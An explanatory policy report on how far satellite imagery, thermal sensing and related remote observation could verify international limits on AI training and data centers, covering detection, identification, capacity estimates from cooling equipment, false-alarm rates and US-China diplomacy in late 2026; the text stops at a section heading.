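# What Remote Sensing Can and Cannot Verify About Limits on AI Development

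## Remote observation and the limits it would have to check

Remote observation means watching a site from outside, without its owner's cooperation, using satellites, aircraft or sensors beyond the fence. States have used it for decades to check compliance with nuclear weapons agreements. More recently, researchers have asked whether it could also help check an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The largest AI systems are developed in data centers, big buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and release nearly all of it as heat, so satellites can record some signs of their operation. It is much less clear what a rival government could safely conclude from those signs.

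*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US policy research organization RAND, points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Arms controllers divide the job of checking into monitoring, which collects observations, and verification, which uses them to judge whether a state is keeping the rule. For example, photographing a new cooling plant is monitoring, while concluding that the plant breaks a treaty is verification, and that conclusion can be wrong even when the photograph is perfect.

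The judgment also has to come early enough for the other parties to respond before the violation matters, a requirement usually called timely warning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are reliable and that arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

National technical means is the arms control term for a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites, that it uses to check another state's compliance. The term overlaps with remote observation, but each covers things the other doesn't. For example, the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, practiced remote observation when it used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Wasil and colleagues extend national technical means to anything a state can do without the other side's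 approval, including remote sensing, whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and energy monitoring, which may rely on grid data obtained by spies. Of these, only remote sensing and power measurements made from outside the site are remote observation.

Espionage also needs no consent, but by recruiting insiders, intercepting communications or breaking into networks, it can uncover facts that leave no trace on the outside of a building. On-site inspection needs the host's permission, because inspectors must enter to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Devices on or beside the chips need still more cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a chip that would prove its rough location by how quickly it answers servers in known locations. This works only if nobody can extract the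 secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. A state can still use remote observation when the other side refuses inspectors and devices and its own spies find nothing.

### Chips, training and a reference run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, and inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Both happen on AI chips, which are processors that do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. A cluster is a set of these chips working together, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling. A data center's workload is the kind of computation it is doing at a given time, which might be training, inference, weather simulation or cryptocurrency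 mining.

Researchers measure the size of a training effort by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it took. They count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

A run fifty times as large, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, serves as a yardstick. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip from the US company Nvidia, taken here as 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they are assumed to deliver 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

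During those days the computers draw about 120 to 210 megawatts of IT power, or 1.2 to 2.1 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the servers and network around it. Cooling and other overhead typically multiply this by about 1.3, for a facility power of roughly 155 to 275 megawatts. We call this the reference run. To look smaller, a developer could do the same work on 10,000 chips at a tenth of the power, but it would take about four years.

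### What states might agree to limit

Wasil and colleagues expect two kinds of violation of a serious agreement, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. The difference matters a great deal to an outside observer because a training run is an activity, while a data center is a physical structure.

The bluntest rule on training is a ban or a pause. Baker and colleagues include a version called a halt, in which a developer refrains from further development or large-scale deployment of a model for as long as it would pose unmanageable security risks. Enforcing a ban on every small experiment would require intrusive checks of small computer rooms and even consumer hardware, so in practice a ban needs a minimum size below which nobody checks.

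A compute threshold bans training runs above some number of FLOP, or requires a license for them. Scher and Thiergart use a threshold as one of their worked examples, though they would prefer international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe. They think the field understands AI safety too poorly to base a rule on safety cases. The size of a run is sometimes a good proxy for risk, but it becomes a worse one as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

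Rules on data centers could cap the computing capacity of a site, or restrict the number, location or internal networking of sites. The simplest such rule is a construction freeze, which in effect sets the cap at whatever is already built. Scher and Thiergart warn that all such caps share a weakness, because chips in several data centers can increasingly train one model together, so a limit on each building does not by itself limit the training run.

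Another kind of limit requires tests before deployment. In Baker and colleagues' example, developers must test future frontier models (those near the leading edge of capability) for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and may not deploy them widely until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know that the deployed model is the one that was tested, which depends on the files on a server.

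### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

So far, no agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, contains any of these limits. In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

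Analysts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying incidents rather than comprehensive governance of AI. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

The talks went somewhat further in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging test methods falls well short of requiring tests, but it is the closest the talks come to a proposed limit.

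Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said more specifically that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Satellite images cannot show whether a military follows such a rule, because it governs who makes decisions inside a command post. The two leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

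US policy is moving away from a freeze on data centers. At the same briefing, Trump promised to keep pushing for construction at home, despite opposition from voters of both parties in the midterm elections, and said he would not allow US companies to build abroad. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

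A limit on AI development is still hypothetical, and so is the task of checking one. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification is worth working on anyway because good methods could help bring about an agreement. Satellites are already in orbit, but they warn that the great majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them.

### Four questions about a site

An analyst who has only remote observation to go on must answer up to four questions about a suspected site.

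1. Does it exist, as a data center and not as a warehouse or a factory?
2. How large is it, in chips or in power?
3. Is it running?
4. What is it computing, and for whom?

Remote observers infer what a site is or does from signatures, which are physical traces such as heat, cooling equipment or power draw. The number of cooling units on a roof gives some idea of the site's size. Thermal infrared imagery, which records the heat that surfaces emit and works by day and by night, gives some indication of its operation. But an owner can hide or disguise a building, and the chips themselves are indoors. A warm roof is only a rough guide to how hard a site is working, and heat alone doesn't distinguish training from inference, because both turn electricity into heat.

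The facts an observer needs depend on the limit. To check a construction freeze, the observer needs to know only whether anything new has been built and how large it is. A cap on capacity requires the same two facts, with the size given as a number. For a pause on all large-scale computing, the observer would also need to know whether a site is running. Most proposals target training in particular, and checking those requires knowing the workload too.

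An analyst can use a site's size and running time to estimate how much computation it has done. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that has run for 145 days at 40% utilization has performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the reference run. A site a tenth as large could not have done that much in the same time, whatever it was computing. But the estimate doesn't show whether the large site trained a model, since it might have used all of those operations to answer customers' questions.

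### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues give the most careful account of what a complete verification scheme would have to establish. They adapted it from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses. Under their scheme, each party first declares, confidentially, which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. A large cluster has thousands of high-end AI chips, and a large use keeps that many busy for several months.

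A verifier then has two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses comply with the rules, which means checking both that the developer really did the training it reported and that the resulting model has the required properties. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, which could take place in a declared data center with spare capacity, in an undeclared data center, or on a large number of chips spread over many places. The scheme is attractive because if every declared use complies and no undeclared use exists, then every large use must comply.

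A verification regime is limited by the type of violation it is least likely to catch. Suppose a regime would catch a false declaration 90% of the time and a hidden site 20% of the time. A violator who knows this will hide a site, so the regime will catch about 20% of violations, however good its other checks are. Baker and colleagues note an exception when a violator commits small offenses in several places that add up to a large one, and they suggest a safety margin in the thresholds to deal with it.

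They then look for sets of methods that could complete every part of this work without help, and find six of these "layers":

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as a chip's power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities, meaning human, signals and cyber intelligence

Baker and colleagues count spying as one of their six layers, but they put satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among fifteen "supplementary" mechanisms. They describe using these images to help find hidden AI data centers, especially when inspectors can follow up on a suspect site.

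They give the same reason for the whole supplementary class, which is that these mechanisms are either too limited in scope to complete any one part of the work or clearly open to circumvention even when a verifier implements them well. Their example for images is that a state could avoid detection by building a data center underwater. They add that the state might still be exposed, because few companies know how to build one and someone at one of those companies might talk.

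This ranking deserves respect, but it rests on argument, and Baker and colleagues ran no trial with imagery. They drew on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own attempts to think of ways around each method, and their paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They compare an existing tool with chip-based and sensor-based layers that, by their own account, will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. They also assume a state determined to conceal its activity, at a scale that starts in the thousands of chips. A hidden site for 5,000 chips needs perhaps 10 megawatts, while the reference run needs at least fifteen times that. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to limit verification to hundreds of thousands of chips, a scale at which imagery might rank higher.

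Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about overhead sensing. They call infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers because the heat is difficult to mask. But their own table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart agree with RAND on the main point. They would rather locate computing power by tracking chips through the supply chain, which is narrow and easier to watch, than by searching for secret data centers, though they would have monitors watch both.

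## Finding a data center and recognizing it as one

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. The first doubt concerns identification, which means establishing that a large structure is a data center. The second concerns classification, which means establishing that the data center holds AI chips. Both steps come after detection, which means noticing that something large is there. Photo interpreters have long made a similar distinction. The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, a US manual for rating how much an analyst can read from an image, separates "detect" from "identify".

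Satellite images can show a construction site before anything in them identifies it as a data center. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that an image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units there. FAS is a US research organization that also studies nuclear sites from above, and it uses "hyperscale" to mean a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An analyst could have detected the project five months before the announcement but could not have identified it from the image, since a shopping mall also starts out with fenced yards.

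### What each sensor records

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, have a resolution of 10 meters, meaning each pixel covers a 10-meter-wide square of ground. The satellites return to a given place every 5 to 10 days, according to EarthDaily's *Data Resolution*. Commercial images have resolutions as fine as about 30 centimeters, and FAS thinks satellites pass often enough that a buyer could always get an image, clouds permitting. FAS puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $144 million.

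No single satellite offers the finest detail, the most frequent visits and the most wavelengths at once, as the satellite operator Planet explains in *What Are the Core Characteristics of Satellite Imagery Resolution?* So a sensible search starts with coarse, frequent images and uses detailed ones only for places that look suspicious.

Pike (1997), in *Resolution Comparison*, judged 10-meter images only marginally adequate for detecting larger buildings, and 1-meter images good enough to identify buildings in general. Very large data centers are easier to detect. Khazna's announced footprint of 100,000 square meters would fill 1,000 of Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels. Identifying them as data centers is harder because the evidence is in the equipment outside. The cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha have fans 5.5 meters across, about half a pixel wide at 10-meter resolution and 11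 pixels wide at 50 centimeters.

Thermal infrared sensors also work at night, but clouds block them too. The sharpest commercial example is SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu says a future constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK, but it has not yet launched those satellites. At 3.5 meters, a big cooling fan covers one or two pixels. FAS expects useful signatures to be visible at that scale but leaves testing this to future work. Heat is more useful for judging whether a site is running than for identifying it as a data center, because steelworks and cement kilns are also hot.

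Radar satellites emit their own microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. This makes them the obvious choice for watching construction in cloudy regions, but their images are harder to interpret because they show shape and texture without color. Shorter wavelengths pick up smaller details. UP42, a seller of satellite images, rates the short X-band as high resolution and the longer C-band as moderate to high. Europe's free Sentinel-1 radar uses C-band and revisits a site roughly every 6 to 12 days.

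Night-light sensors measure how bright the ground is after dark. The standard one, VIIRS, covers the whole Earth every night at about 750 meters per pixel, and analysts usually work with monthly averages because clouds block the view. In Buncher's comparison of images of Urbana, Illinois, the night lights separate town from country but show less detail than Sentinel-2. A single pixel can cover an entire data center campus. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so a site drawing 200 megawatts may look no brighter than a distribution center's parking lot.

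### What a data center looks like from above

The evidence useful for identifying a data center is therefore mostly optical. FAS describes each piece of equipment visible at a large data center. Nearly all of it is recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters, although the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally require a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. Chillers draw heat out of the data halls' cooling loop, and cooling towers release heat to the atmosphere. The following table also includes some pitfalls that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has run into.

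| Feature | Appearance from above | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building around, with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses have a similar footprint, though trucks and loading bays line their edges |
| Substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power | A gray lot with steel frames and transformer boxes | It may serve a neighbor, or sit indoors, as in the UAE and often in China |
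| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans beside the hall | Each box looks like a plain container |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites take their power from a plant elsewhere |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | Air-cooled condensers look much the same, and Epoch once confused the two |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Some sites keep their chillers indoors |

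No single feature is enough to identify a data center. FAS judges that the main hall of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, might not be recognizable without the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centers relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. This combination is good evidence that a building is not a warehouse, which has no use for a row of chillers, but weaker evidence that it is not a semiconductor plant, which also needs cooling, backup power and a substation.

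Some data centers are hard to recognize by their external cooling equipment. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as newer chips produce more heat per building. But a state trying to avoid notice could accept older chips or a less efficient building.

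FAS's report lists many limitations, only some of which would hinder a government. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Free images give the user no control over date or sharpness, and interpreting either kind takes training. These are serious obstacles for a newspaper or a local campaign group, but minor ones for a state that already has satellites and analysts.

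Some limitations apply to anyone trying to identify a data center remotely. Equipment varies between companies and countries, and some of it may be absent or belong to the building next door. Clouds and smoke hide the ground. Optical images don't show the inside of a building, although images of the foundations taken during construction can show how the rows of racks will run. Smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and have none of the distinctive equipment. FAS concludes that it may not be feasible to identify even hyperscale sites without knowing their location in advance, because the buildings can be too generic.

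Its author is a trained imagery analyst who helped annotate Epoch's images, so this conclusion deserves weight. But it is a judgment that nobody has yet tested by giving analysts an unlabeled region and counting the data centers they find.

Imagery is much more useful once analysts know where to look. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork only neared completion around August. At Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from that October.

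### How trackers find sites

Public trackers mostly learn of a site from text and then turn to images. Epoch finds data centers through company announcements, news outlets, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier work on chip clusters. For example, a *New York Times* article first alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers knew the data centers were in Madison County but didn't know the address. They scanned images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

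Some data centers are first discovered in images. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, though a tip had already narrowed that search to one business park.

Academic inventories work in the same order. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) starts from listings, then uses very high-resolution aerial and satellite images to confirm location and measure floor area. When it had several size estimates for a building, it prioritized the figure from Baxtel, a commercial directory, over its own map measurement.

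In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 16 September 2026 the estimate was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI gives 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates these percentages by estimating how much computing capacity chipmakers have sold and what fraction of it is in the data centers on its list.

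The other 54% shouldn't be read as hidden, because Epoch doesn't try to list everything. It mostly includes data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, prioritizes the largest and covers the United States best. It warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. The rise from 15% to 44% in ten months came during a deliberate expansion of the research, so much of the earlier gap probably existed because nobody had done the work yet.

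The missing share is still large in absolute terms. In late November the database held 96 sites totaling 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. If the uncounted chips do about as much computing per watt as the counted ones, they represent around 18 gigawatts, enough to power roughly a hundred reference runs at once. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 35 gigawatts.

The coverage figure is also weak evidence of what images could achieve alone, because nearly every site on the list has an owner who announced it, a local government that published a permit or a reporter who wrote about it. A secret military data center would have none of these. It is also much easier to learn who bought a chip than which building it went to. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites an Epoch count in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier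 AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had placed only 15% in a particular facility.

Classification also relies almost entirely on text. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compiled a list of 9,946 data centers worldwide from 14,939 web pages. It then searched for site-specific public evidence of AI use, found 451 candidate observations and confirmed 181 of them. It treats the other facilities as unresolved rather than free of AI, because evidence of AI use there may simply not have been published. Epoch AI usually infers which chips a site holds from its owner and opening date. It assumes, for example, that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia's B200 chips. That is a reasonable guess for Microsoft, but a verifier could hardly use this method on a site whose owner it couldn't identify.

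*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic than FAS about finding unknown sites. It concludes that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, primarily by satellite. Under the assumptions behind the reference run, such a site draws 12 to 21 megawatts of IT power, well below the size at which FAS thinks the visual signs become reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* treats cooling equipment as the key difference between data centers and other buildings, and considers detection infeasible without some such difference. Its optimism seems reasonable for sites as large as the reference run needs, at 155 megawatts or more. At 20 megawatts, its conclusion depends on the assumption that the owner left the chillers in view.

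### Automatic search and its false alarms

Human analysts can't examine every roof in a large country, so a nationwide search would need software. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, tested how well current image models recognize infrastructure, including data centers, in free Sentinel images. They collected 18,756 image tiles, each 600 meters square, and took the labels from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of real targets that the model finds:

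F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model scored 0.776 out of a possible 1 on data centers, behind only airports (0.853) and train stations (0.821). One model family did worse with radar (0.488) than with optical images (0.714), but the researchers scaled the radar data differently from the model's training data, which may have lowered the radar score.

A score of 0.776 at 10 meters is better than Pike's rule of thumb would suggest, but the test was much easier than a search. Each tile has a known facility at its center, and the model only has to classify it. The other types include solar farms, sewage plants and airports, but no warehouses or factories. On the other hand, the score may understate the model's performance, since Guthrie and colleagues did not check the labels worldwide and some apparent errors may be mistakes in the map. FAS describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily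 conceptual", which still seems right for a real search.

A detector that does well on test images can do much worse across a whole country. *OGNet* (2020) trained a neural network to spot oil refineries from above. On test images, the network found every refinery, and 75% of its alarms were right. Its accuracy of 99.6% implies that it raised a false alarm on about 0.4% of the images without a refinery. When the researchers ran it across the United States, it flagged 1,902 places, even after they removed two regions full of false alarms. On review, 114 were refineries, 336 were petroleum terminals, a related kind of facility, and the other 1,452 (76%) were neither. The network found only 108 of the 147 refineries in existing databases.

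This is the base-rate problem. When the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces more false alarms than finds. If a country has H hidden data centers and N other large industrial buildings, and the detector catches a fraction d of the first group and wrongly flags a fraction f of the second, the number of suspect sites is

suspects = d × H + f × N

Suppose a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings and 2,000 of them are data centers, close to the 2,132 that *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) counted in the contiguous United States. A detector that catches 90% of data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag 1,800 data centers and 1,980 other buildings. Nearly half of the buildings it flagged would be data centers.

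But a verifier already knows about most of the data centers. If the country has declared 1,990 of them and is concealing 10, crossing the declared sites off the list leaves 1,989 suspects, of which 9 are hidden data centers, or one in 221. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would be about one in 1,100. With a rate of 0.1%, far lower than OGNet's on its own test images, it would be one in 23.

Analysts could greatly narrow the list by buying a sharp image of each of the 1,989 suspected sites and checking for chillers, generators and a substation. At $1,000 an image, this would cost about $2 million, which is trivial for a government. If they wrongly keep 5% of the false alarms and lose none of the real sites, 108 suspected sites will remain, 9 of them real. They would need another source, such as a spy or an inspector, to identify those 9, because better pictures of the same roofs would mostly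 lead them to the same mistakes.

The 90% detection rate is the weakest number in the example. It holds only if hidden data centers look like the others, and their owner has good reason to make them look different. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is much easier than putting it underwater. If disguise cuts the detection rate to 20%, the same search yields 2 real sites among 1,982 suspects, and the verifier cannot tell that it missed eight.

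False alarms become easier to manage over time because a building that analysts have cleared can stay cleared unless somebody alters it. If the country completes 4,000 large industrial buildings a year, a 1% false-alarm rate adds about 40 suspects. Software for spotting new construction is also more developed. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a model that uses images taken over time by several satellites to find heavy construction across wide areas, including sites where crews have only begun clearing land. The published results are example images without error rates, and an analyst would learn from an alert, as from the first picture of Ajman, only that somebody is building something large.

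## From cooling equipment to computing capacity

Once analysts know that a building is a data center, they can estimate its size from the same cooling equipment that helped them identify it, because that equipment must be able to remove all the heat the computers give off. Epoch AI has published a method for estimating the number of chips and their speed from the cooling units, but only the first part of the method relies on satellite imagery.

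### From fans to operations

Analysts start by working out what kind of cooling a site uses and counting the units. The heat that the plant can remove is

cooling capacity = number of units × capacity per unit

The image shows the number of cooling units but not the capacity of each one. Epoch AI estimates the capacity from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space, using a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For the Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, the estimated total is 210.5 megawatts. Epoch checked this against a permit document that lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's conversion, 3 gallons per minute carry off about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, which gives a total of about 212 megawatts.

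The next two formulas turn heat into electrical power:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1, because the plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is facility power divided by IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Nobody can measure either ratio from above, but the choice between 1.2 and 1.4 changes the result by only 17%, because computers use by far the most power in an AI data center, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. An analyst can also estimate facility power from a substation or a row of gas turbines, then divide by the PUE to get IT power.

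After that the analyst has to fill the building with chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

One H100 draws 700 watts, according to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers the other IT equipment in the building. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74, derived from one of Nvidia's servers. Applying that factor to the H100 gives 1.22 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 82,000 H100s.

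The last two formulas are

operations per second = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

total operations = operations per second × utilization × running time

Of the quantities in this calculation, an analyst reads only the type, number and dimensions of the cooling units directly from the image. Utilization is assumed to be 40% in the reference run. The chip type, which determines the power and speed of each chip, is also an assumption. External signs of activity give some evidence about the running time.

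### How far off the estimate can be

Product specifications show that a cooling unit's capacity can range from half to twice what Epoch AI's fit predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The main reason is fan speed, according to TechSpot's account of Epoch's caveats. FAS points out that an analyst can count cooling towers but cannot tell how fast their fans turn.

Epoch AI says its errors have been much smaller in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. When it compared its predictions with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of those figures. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data. Its more cautious published figure is that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the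 true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

Even an exact figure for cooling capacity would not settle a building's IT power. *Google Omaha*, Epoch's page for the site, gives each building 79 megawatts of IT power. One of those buildings has 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and dividing that by Google's peak PUE, the largest overhead the method allows, leaves 175 megawatts. Epoch also had regulatory filings for Omaha, but an analyst who had only the towers would have credited the building with more than twice its IT power. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips.

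Mistaking the type of cooling can cause even larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which uses air-cooled condensers, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch caught the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but it might well have missed an error that inflated the estimate by 50%.

The Colossus site in Memphis is a useful test because its capacity is public. FAS reports that Epoch's estimates run from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. FAS considers these figures consistent, and they are, but so wide a range would also fit a site of 200 or 500 megawatts.

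The substations at Colossus were a better guide. The local utility had marked two of them on a satellite image and listed a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for the larger. A third looked about as large as that one, so FAS inferred another 150 megawatts, and the utility did announce that much more. The chip count gives a similar total. xAI advertises 200,000 chips, and if each drew as much power as an H100, the facility would need roughly 317 megawatts. Both checks depend on figures published by the utility or xAI.

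Estimates of facility power vary less when enough documents are available. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, some direct reports and others its own models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

### Chip numbers and chip types

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have studied the data center industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary, they reasoned that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from the images. FAS replies that images cannot show chips indoors, but do let analysts independently check visible infrastructure and construction progress, and make broad estimates of capacity.

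In this reply, FAS concedes most of the argument about chips but defends its power estimates. It has the better case on power, since an estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is crude but informative. Heim and Pilz are still right that this isn't an estimate of consumption, because cooling equipment indicates the most power a site can use, and the owner may be using much less.

Their objection about chips holds up well, as two of Epoch's own entries show. Google's site in Omaha has 237 megawatts of IT power for about 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.19 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for about 81,000, or 2.10 kilowatts each. The Google site gets 76% more computing per watt because it uses Google's own TPU chips, while Huawei uses its Ascend 910B and 910C. An analyst who knew the power but not whose chips were inside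 could misjudge computing capacity by that much.

Both chip figures are also estimates. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies a building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development zone. If all the racks were full, the site would hold around 107,000 H100-equivalents.

The age of the chips matters even more than their maker. Epoch's timeline for Omaha gives running totals as each building opens. The following table assumes that each increase comes from the new building.

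| Omaha building | Opening | IT power added | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1.98 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.65 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first on the same power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt generally grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, which would give a factor of about seven over the same period. By contrast, Epoch projects that a Horinger building with Huawei chips, expected in February 2028, will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If both projections come true, an analyst in 2028 will need to know whether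 a building holds Google's chips or Huawei's to estimate its capacity to within a factor of 18. An owner could also replace the chips in an old building with newer ones that use the same power, without changing how the cooling units outside look.

A large data center may have no AI chips. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 225 to 1,100 data centers between 10 and 100 megawatts, then large enough to host a major training run, and that only a small fraction of them had a sizable AI cluster. The chain of formulas would assign all of them a large AI capacity. Cooling equipment can partly distinguish AI data centers from others, because AI chips produce more heat in the same space than ordinary servers do. Epoch AI found cooling typical of AI work in two of the three zones at the Horinger campus, but not in the third.

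Epoch AI infers which chips a data center uses from its owner and opening date, allowing one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. To avoid circular reasoning, it excludes estimates of chip ownership that come from its own analysis of data centers. It sometimes also uses the owner's statements. According to 404 Media, its count of 110,000 Nvidia chips at xAI's Colossus 2 drew on tweets by Elon Musk and on gas turbines that looked connected.

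Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the institute could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. A government hiding a site would publish no permits and might not reveal which chips it had bought, so it would be safer to expect margins closer to the factor of two.

### Where the reference run comes from

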